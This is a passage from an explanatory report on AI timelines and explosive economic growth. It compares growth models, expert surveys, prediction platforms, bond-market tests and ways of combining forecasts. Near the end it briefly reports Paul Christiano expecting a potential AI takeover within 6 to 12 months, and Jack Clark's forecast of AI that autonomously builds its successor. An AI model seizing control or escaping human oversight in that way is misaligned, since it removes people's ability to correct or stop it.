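The result assumes that the people who used to do the first task now do nothing. If they move to the second task and do it as well as the people already there, b doubles too and output reaches 4. Erdil and Besiroglu include this movement of workers in their formula.

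Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, leave it out of theirs. If tasks that account for a share s of GDP become free and nothing else changes, they calculate that

output multiplies by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Tasks that become free | Share of GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19x | 1.5x | 3.4x |
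| Half the economy | 50% | 1.35x | 2x | 8x |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6x | 20x | 8,000x |

With the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, free and unlimited cognitive work would raise output by 19%, less than the economy gains in ten years of ordinary growth. The gain would be 79% if the displaced workers were as productive in the remaining tasks as the people and machines already there. That is an upper limit, because few accountants, for example, could immediately work well as electricians.

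The choice of σ matters even more. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates between 0.45 and 0.87, but these measure how easily machines replace workers across the whole economy. Machines can replace workers partly by taking over new tasks, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves could be lower.

### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

The table describes one-off gains. To study growth, Jones and Tonetti built a model in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. A company switches a task to machines when they become as cheap as people, so the switch saves nothing at first, but the company benefits later because machines keep improving at the task faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of their later growth in total factor productivity, the part of output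 growth that extra labour and capital do not explain.

In the first simulation, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across American business. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines everywhere improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

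These figures are provisional. An earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti put the 2060 gain in the slow case at 19%, and a later version of the fast case has growth reaching 13% by 2040. The fast case also starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are too early unless the economy has already departed from its past growth trend.

The estimates of past automation are less reliable. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half the tool's estimate, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

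They also cannot say whether automation will eventually reach every task. They ran the model with full automation, with 3% of tasks permanently left to people, and with a human share that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. In the slow simulation, growth looks the same in all three cases for 75 years, so ordinary growth today is not evidence that some work will always need people.

### When the limit moves

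A slow task stops being a weak link that limits output once AI can do it. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts at least 30% growth by 2040, mainly because it predicts earlier automation than Jones does. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

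In Jones and Tonetti's data, the share of tasks left to people fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, halving about every 40 years. In their model, each halving multiplies output per person by about 2.7 if capital's share of income stays constant. For growth to reach 30% a year, the share of tasks left to people would therefore have to halve roughly every four years, ten times as fast as it has since 1950.

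In some forecasts of AI research, automation moves faster than that. In the worked example based on Kwa's model, the share of research tasks left to people falls from 60% to 1% in under seven years, halving almost six times. For output to grow explosively, the rest of the economy would have to be automated at a comparable pace, including work that needs robots, buildings and permits.

Productivity could also rise in jumps even if AI improves steadily. Demirer, Horton and colleagues find this when they model jobs as chains of steps. A slightly better AI system might take over several neighbouring steps at once, so that a person no longer has to check the work between them.

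Jones agrees that growth could explode, but expects it to happen slowly. His example is self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the American defence research agency, held a race for them in 2005. But he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### Acemoglu's 2024 estimate

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made a much lower estimate for the following decade. He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of work and that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of that within ten years. He put the average cost saving on those tasks at about 14%. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives

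0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

This is a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data and estimated 0.7 points a year, according to Jones and Tonetti.

Acemoglu's inputs are out of date. He took the cost savings from experiments with early chatbots, and the share of exposed work worth automating, 23%, from a study of computer vision. Neither source covered agents that can complete software tasks lasting hours. If companies automated all the exposed work and saved twice as much on it as he assumed, his method would give productivity growth of 5.7% over the decade, or nearly 0.6 points a year.

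His overall result could still be more accurate than his inputs, since companies may adopt AI slowly. But even generous inputs can't produce explosive growth, because the method calculates a one-off saving on existing tasks. It leaves out AI's effect on research and the possibility that later AI will do much more of the work. The result is therefore a forecast of how early generative AI would affect productivity, and is of little use for predicting the effects of AGI.

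### Five obstacles to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth and judge each "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent it. Besiroglu had debated many of these objections with the economist Matt Clancy in *The Great Inflection* (2023). The two assume that AI can do most or all human tasks and ask whether growth would then run at ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Clancy puts the probability at 10% to 20%, and Besiroglu puts it at 65%.

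Regulation could restrict either the training of AI or its use. Besiroglu replies that training costs fall by about 60% a year, so restrictions on training would need ever more surveillance. Countries would also have strong reasons to abandon shared restrictions. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers got both out. These arguments work better against restrictions on training than against restrictions on use, because cheaper models do not remove the need for a medical licence or planning permission. Regulation becomes a strong objection to the growth forecast if most large economies keep people in charge of big sectors such as health and construction for decades.

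Shortages of energy, land and physical capital would eventually stop growth, but perhaps not soon. Sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could grow a hundredfold even if the economy used these resources no more efficiently than it does now. At 30% growth a year, that would take more than 17 years.

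Slow construction could limit growth well before then. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year, with peaks of about 15%, so explosive growth would mean doubling the best pace on record. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help achieve this. The best early evidence would be how quickly robots can build power stations, mines and more robots.

Clancy's third concern is that research often has to wait for slow physical processes. Diseases take time to progress, crops take time to grow, and engineers have to build a rocket before they can test it. Besiroglu expects AI to run many experiments at once, design them better and replace some of them with simulations. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, including four years of waiting for results in patients. Making everything else instant would make development 2.5 times as fast. If better trials also halved the wait, development would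 be five times as fast. The speed-up will vary by industry, and AI research faces only some of these delays.

People may also prefer that humans provide certain services. Computers play better chess than any person, but audiences still watch human tournaments. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that this preference protects 5% to 10% of tasks from automation. They calculate that even if people kept 25% of tasks and σ were only one third, output could rise eightfold, assuming displaced workers move to those tasks. An eightfold rise produces 30% annual growth only if it happens within eight years. They accept that these same values could plausibly block explosive growth when they discuss unreliable AI that needs human supervision.

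The protected share could also grow. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gives the example of baristas. Machines can already pour coffee, but people who get richer can afford to pay someone to do it. A forecaster should look at what households buy as automated goods get cheaper, rather than assume today's spending pattern will last.

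The fifth obstacle is slow automation. In Clancy's simplified example, machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, which frees just enough people to offset ideas getting harder to find, so growth stays at 2%. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that forecasts of AI progress imply much faster automation. They put the largest plausible gap between AI's first visible economic effects and full automation at about ten orders of magnitude of training compute. If effective compute grows 7.8x a year, closing that gap would take 11 years.

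But compute determines when AI can do a task, and companies may take much longer to use it. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for a transition as long as 30 to 40 years. If automation eventually raised output 10,000-fold, growth would average 30% a year over 35 years but only 12% a year over 80. When tasks are strong complements, most of the gain comes near the end, so even a slow transition could finish with explosive growth. Measuring how long most companies take to adopt a capability after it first works is therefore as important as measuring the capability itself.

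Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI's spread, though he does not think any single obstacle would be enough to prevent explosive growth. He also expects the products of sectors that escape these bottlenecks to become cheap, and those sectors to shrink as a share of GDP. Small differences in how seriously forecasters take each obstacle add up. If each of the five obstacles independently has a 15% chance of preventing explosive growth, there is a 44% chance that none does. Raising each obstacle's chance to 30% lowers that to 17%, which is within Clancy's range.

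Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the obstacles are not independent, because AI clever enough to get around one could probably get around others. This supports their estimate of about even odds of explosive growth, and they consider anything below 20% unreasonably low. Clancy uses the same dependence to argue the opposite, since several of Besiroglu's replies would fail together if AI turned out to be less powerful than Besiroglu expects.

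### What output shows in 2026

The clearest example of weak links so far comes from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Amdahl's law gives that result if coding used to take 36% of the work behind a release and the rest got no faster. Downloads did not rise to match, so the 30% increase may overstate the value of the extra software. Some of the benefit could come later, once companies reorganise testing, design and sales around faster coding.

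For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 company executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the companies used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or almost 0.5% a year, which is several times Acemoglu's estimate but far too little for explosive growth. They used AI themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so many may know little about what newer agents can do.

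National productivity statistics are unlikely to settle the question soon. An effect of half a percentage point a year is hard to detect when US productivity growth can swing by several points from one quarter to the next.

Investment in AI also makes total output harder to interpret. If worldwide AI spending grew 1.7x to reach $1 trillion in 2026, the increase equalled about a third of a percent of world output. Statisticians count that spending as output whether or not the new data centres make anyone more productive. So strong growth during the build-up is weak evidence for a growth explosion, and a single weak year is little evidence against one.

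### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth. He reasoned that if computers were becoming good substitutes for other inputs, productivity growth should accelerate and capital should earn a rising share of income. The capital stock should also grow ever faster relative to output, and information technology should make up more of that stock. Most of his tests did not find the predicted changes, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

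Newer data change this only a little. Jones and Tonetti put capital's share of income at 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023, so one sign has moved in the direction the growth forecast predicts. At that pace, the share would take almost another century to reach 80%. Most of the rise came before generative AI, so it may have other causes.

In Jones's chart, information technology's share of US output has stayed at only a few percent since 1985, as we would expect if weak links limit growth. Computers have spread everywhere, but their prices have fallen fast enough to keep spending on them a small part of the economy.

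The capital-share test could also miss an acceleration. In the version of Jones and Tonetti's model where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth rises while capital's share stays near 36%. Capital's share holds steady because the remaining human tasks become more valuable as machines take over the others. Measuring how fast machines take over tasks would be a more direct test, though nobody yet does this well.

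### What GDP can miss

GDP values goods and services at their prices, so an industry can improve enormously and still add little to it. Suppose software is 2% of spending and its output doubles every year. At first this adds about two percentage points to growth. But if the price of software falls by more than half each year, its share of spending shrinks, and so does its contribution to growth.

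This partly reflects a real limit, because more software doesn't build houses or care for patients. But GDP also omits benefits people don't pay for. Ruan (2026) notes in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a digital good's price can approach zero even when its benefit is immense. Conversable Economist suggests that longer, healthier lives could be worth more than AI's entire effect on economic growth. GDP would count the drugs and the extra work, but not the value of the added years.

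Past errors in measuring growth look too small to hide an explosion. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have raised US growth by 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014. Other estimates are larger, but still well below one percentage point. Statistical agencies can be slow to include new products, and they often don't record what companies spend on reorganising around new technology. These problems could hide a modest gain from AI for several years. But to report 30% growth as 3%, agencies would have to keep missing most of the economy's new output.

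Measured growth could also stay low during a transformation if people spend most of their income on services that only people can provide. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that energy use, chip production and military strength could still grow explosively. A forecaster worried about these should track them directly, because they could change dramatically even if world output never grows by 30% in a year.

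## Comparing the results with surveys, markets and past forecasts

The models of AI progress and of growth all depend on guessed parameters, so their results are worth comparing with forecasts made in other ways. The comparison only helps if both forecasts concern the same event and the other forecasters didn't take their dates from the models.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. The survey by Grace and colleagues was the third. For the fourth, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers in December 2024, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The table shows the year by which respondents collectively thought each milestone had a 50% chance of being reached.

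| Survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Machines could do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Over eight years, the expected wait for the first milestone fell from 45 years to 18, and every revision shortened it. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now, so this pattern suggests that researchers have been reacting too slowly. thezvi similarly criticizes people who shortened their timelines after METR's assessment of Anthropic, since the companies had already been describing their internal pace of development.

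The 2042 date also comes from old survey responses. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, but respondents answered two months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Portfolio adds that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

In the 2024 survey the two milestones are still 56 years apart. This may be partly because respondents answer the question about all occupations just after considering several particular jobs, including one they expect to be among the last to be automated. The question about tasks doesn't prompt them to think of the hardest case.

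The wording of each question also matters. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some respondents estimate the chance of a milestone by given years, while others name the years by which the chance will reach given levels. The first version tends to produce later dates. Someone who says the chance will reach 50% by 2045 might put it at only 35% when asked directly about 2045. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can move the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

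AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations, which gives a 20% chance of full automation being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The combined figures summarise the responses fairly, but a forecaster checking a model of AI capability should use the first column, because its question is closer to what the model predicts.

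A looser definition gives much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, which defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years, so the median was a little over two years away. Yet 52% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, and some respondents may have had different systems in mind when they answered the two questions.

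### Panels and prediction platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events). Its demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and to cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

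The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

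The panel's often-quoted median of 2050 for AGI applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the panel's probabilities by 0.8, the chance that it does, gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 50% by about 2057 and 60% by 2065.

The panel's short-term forecasts are easier to test. The median expert expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours at that success rate in March 2026. Reaching eight hours takes 1.4 more doublings, which would be complete by about September 2026 if each took four months, or by December if each took 196 days. For the experts' median of 2030 to be right, the trend would have to slow sharply.

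The experts also gave a 35% chance that AI would affect society at least as much by 2040 as agriculture did. That seems inconsistent with a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. They may think AI can transform society without meeting such a strict definition of AGI. The two figures also aren't strictly comparable, because the first is an average and the second comes from medians.

In a smaller study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration was, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

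If effective compute grew 15x a year in the earlier period, it would have to grow about 3,400x a year for two years to meet the question's threshold. The 1.9x acceleration that METR later found at Anthropic corresponds to only about 170x a year. METR's finding is therefore evidence that progress has been faster than most people expected, but the event in the question hasn't happened.

METR also asked how the forecasts would change if AI did better than people at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%. The experts' median hardly moved, so they apparently thought this ability alone wouldn't be enough. They considered the acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

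The two groups disagreed far more about what would follow. For each of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling within a year, the median expert gave at least an 18% chance and the median superforecaster less than 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. With 18 participants, the medians could easily shift, but they suggest that the superforecasters' doubts about explosive change are more about the physical world than about AI research.

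Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, have moved much further than the surveys. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts based on its definitions have fallen from around 50 years away to about five. In July 2026, the site's forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system, which has to pass a stricter test that includes robotics. Metaculus attracts people who follow AI closely. This helps them notice new evidence quickly, but it also means that many of them read the same forecasts.

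### What economists expect

The closest outside check on a growth forecast is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents predicted US growth both without assuming a scenario and under three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them today.

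| Group | Annual growth 2045–2049, all things considered | Growth in the rapid scenario | 10th to 90th percentile, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. Their median growth forecast for that scenario is below the 4.06% average of 1951 to 1973, and their 90th percentile is less than a quarter of the explosive rate. The growth models examined earlier give about 30% a year if AI workers are cheap and can replace people everywhere.

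Economists who expected modest growth most often cited slow adoption, as with electricity and computers. This is a good reason to expect little extra growth by 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s, almost 20 years after the scenario's systems exist. Some also argued that no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth. But explosive growth in the models comes from buying additional workers, which no past economy could do.

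Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run outcomes came mainly from different views about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than about how fast AI would progress. Agreeing on when AGI will arrive would therefore leave much of the disagreement about growth unresolved.

The medians could also hide a minority who expect much faster growth. If one economist in ten expected 30% growth, the median would barely change, and the combined distributions would not distinguish that forecast from one of 11%, because they group all growth above 10% together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs, and some doubted that US GDP would still be a relevant measure.

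The 14% also needs careful interpretation, because respondents were predicting which scenario a panel of experts would consider the closest match, with no option for "none of these". The panel could choose a scenario even if parts of it had not come true. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers pointed out an error in how it had interpreted a similar question, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

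### Individual judgements

Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI system "powerful enough that it could autonomously build its own successor". The Decoder reported that he gave about a 30% chance for 2027. His milestone is closer to the AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher than to AGI.

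Clark has access to evidence that outsiders lack, including unreleased models and internal research results. But Anthropic benefits when investors and customers expect rapid progress. We can't determine from either fact how far to adjust his 60%. A published record of forecasts with clear definitions would be more useful than guesses about his motives.

Some people outside the companies now expect events to move at least as fast. thezvi reports that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and has called for a pause. His forecast and the AI Futures Project's November revision both followed METR's assessment of Anthropic, so they aren't independent, and counting them as two confirmations would give that assessment too much weight.

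### The interest-rate test

Bond prices offer a check that doesn't depend on asking anyone for an opinion. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that an expectation of explosive growth should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be far richer later have less reason to save now, and companies want to borrow for profitable projects. Lenders must then offer savers a higher return. In the standard model,

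real rate = δ + θ × growth of consumption

Here δ measures impatience, and θ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. With δ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30%, if certain, gives 31%. An expected catastrophe also raises the rate, because people save less if they expect to die before they can spend the money.

Investors are uncertain, which makes the effect much smaller. Suppose a bond matures in T years, and there is a probability p that well before then its owner will be either dead or so rich that the payment hardly matters. The bond is then worth 1 − p times its usual price, and its annual yield rises by roughly −ln(1 − p)/T.

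| Chance of explosive growth or catastrophe well before the bond matures | Added to a 10-year real yield | Added to a 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 33% | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 16 points | 5.4 points |

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that interest rates in early 2023 were too low for investors to expect transformative AI soon. From then until the end of 2025, inflation-protected US government bonds mostly yielded between 1% and 3%. A 10-year yield in that range is hard to reconcile with a 50% chance of explosive growth within a few years. A 30-year yield of 2.5% is less informative, because it could reflect either no allowance for AI or an ordinary rate of about 1.2% plus a premium for a one-third chance of explosive growth.

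The test measures what investors believe, and they may be wrong. If they are, someone who knows better could in theory profit by betting on higher rates. But few investors can hold such a bet for a decade, and the winnings would matter least if the bet paid off.

Other forces move interest rates. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down. If the gains go mostly to a few owners of AI companies, other savers have no reason to expect to be richer. Companies borrowing to build data centres can push rates up even if their investors expect only ordinary profits. A forecaster should therefore treat a rise in real rates as weak evidence until they know how much of it comes from current borrowing.

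### How past forecasts did

Very few long-range forecasts of AGI have come due, so nobody can say which method is well calibrated over decades. Forecasts of AI test results come due much sooner, and they have usually been too cautious. In July 2025, AI achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts had given it 8.6%. A forecaster who had given it 50% would deserve about 22 times as much credit as the superforecasters on that question, though one question isn't enough to decide whom to trust.

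Within weeks, the panel's 2026 forecasts were at risk of proving too low. Panellists expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be between 3 and 4 hours, but METR published the 3.1-hour result for Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

Forecasts of AGI itself, such as Moravec's date of 2010, have more often been too early. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* cites Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025. When that date came, frontier models still failed at much ordinary office work. Dario Amodei forecast AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and the end of 2027 is still more than a year away.

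These two kinds of error are compatible. AI can pass a test sooner than experts expect, and the test can turn out to measure less of the job than they thought. A forecaster who corrects for past pessimism about benchmarks should mainly make the benchmark dates earlier, and shift the AGI date by less.

Whether events are ahead of or behind the *AI 2027* scenario depends on what is measured. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project looked at many kinds of events and judged that they were running behind the scenario. In November Lifland and colleagues looked only at AI's contribution to the speed of research, and calculated that it is five months ahead of the scenario if METR is right about Anthropic. In both cases the group was assessing its own work.

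According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. The authors kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year, though readers often treat the scenario's dates as the authors' best guess. The most likely year comes before the median when most of a forecast's uncertainty is on the late side, so an arrival in 2028 would not have surprised him.

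### Combining three forecasts

To combine the sources into one distribution, a forecaster should first match their definitions as closely as possible, then average the probabilities they give for fixed dates. Averaging their median dates instead would hide how much the sources disagree.

This example combines forecasts from the AI Futures Project, Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The AI Futures Project gives a range for the chance that TED-AI, its version of AGI, arrives before 2028 if no one deliberately slows progress. The midpoint of that range is 50%, and multiplying it by an assumed 80% chance of no such slowdown gives 40%. Metaculus gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2032. The panel's figures for 2040 and 2050 account for its 20% chance that its members won't agree this century that AGI exists. All the other entries in the three source columns are assumptions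 that extend these figures.

| AGI by the end of | AI Futures Project | Metaculus | Expert panel | Equal weights | Half the weight on the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40% | 10% | 3% | 18% | 14% |
| 2032 | 75% | 50% | 10% | 45% | 36% |
| 2040 | 90% | 72% | 22% | 61% | 52% |
| 2050 | 95% | 84% | 40% | 73% | 65% |

With equal weights, the median is mid-2035. Mistakenly using the AI Futures Project's dates for a superhuman AI researcher, say 60% by 2027 and 90% by 2032, would move the median to the end of 2032. Forgetting that the panel's dates assume AGI arrives this century would make the median only about six months earlier than mid-2035.

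The last column allows for shared inputs. Metaculus forecasters can read METR's charts and the AI Futures Project's updates, so the agreement between the two forecasts may partly reflect the same evidence counted twice. Treating them as one source moves the median to early 2040, a bigger change than either of the mistakes above. Many forecasters use the same few measurements, which weakens Sarma and colleagues' argument that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods.

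The same caution applies to sources that predict slower progress or a wider range of outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as plausible that progress by 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. The report draws on research by the Forecasting Research Institute, so treating it as a fourth source would partly count the institute's work twice.

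Past accuracy could justify different weights. If a forecaster gives the panel only 20% because it was too pessimistic about benchmarks, and gives the other two sources 40% each, the median moves to autumn 2032. The choice of weights alone can shift the date by more than seven years.

The panel's column also doesn't show how widely the experts' opinions range. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, in an earlier round, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Averaging every expert's full distribution would preserve both, and would probably give more weight to very early and very late dates than a single median forecast does.
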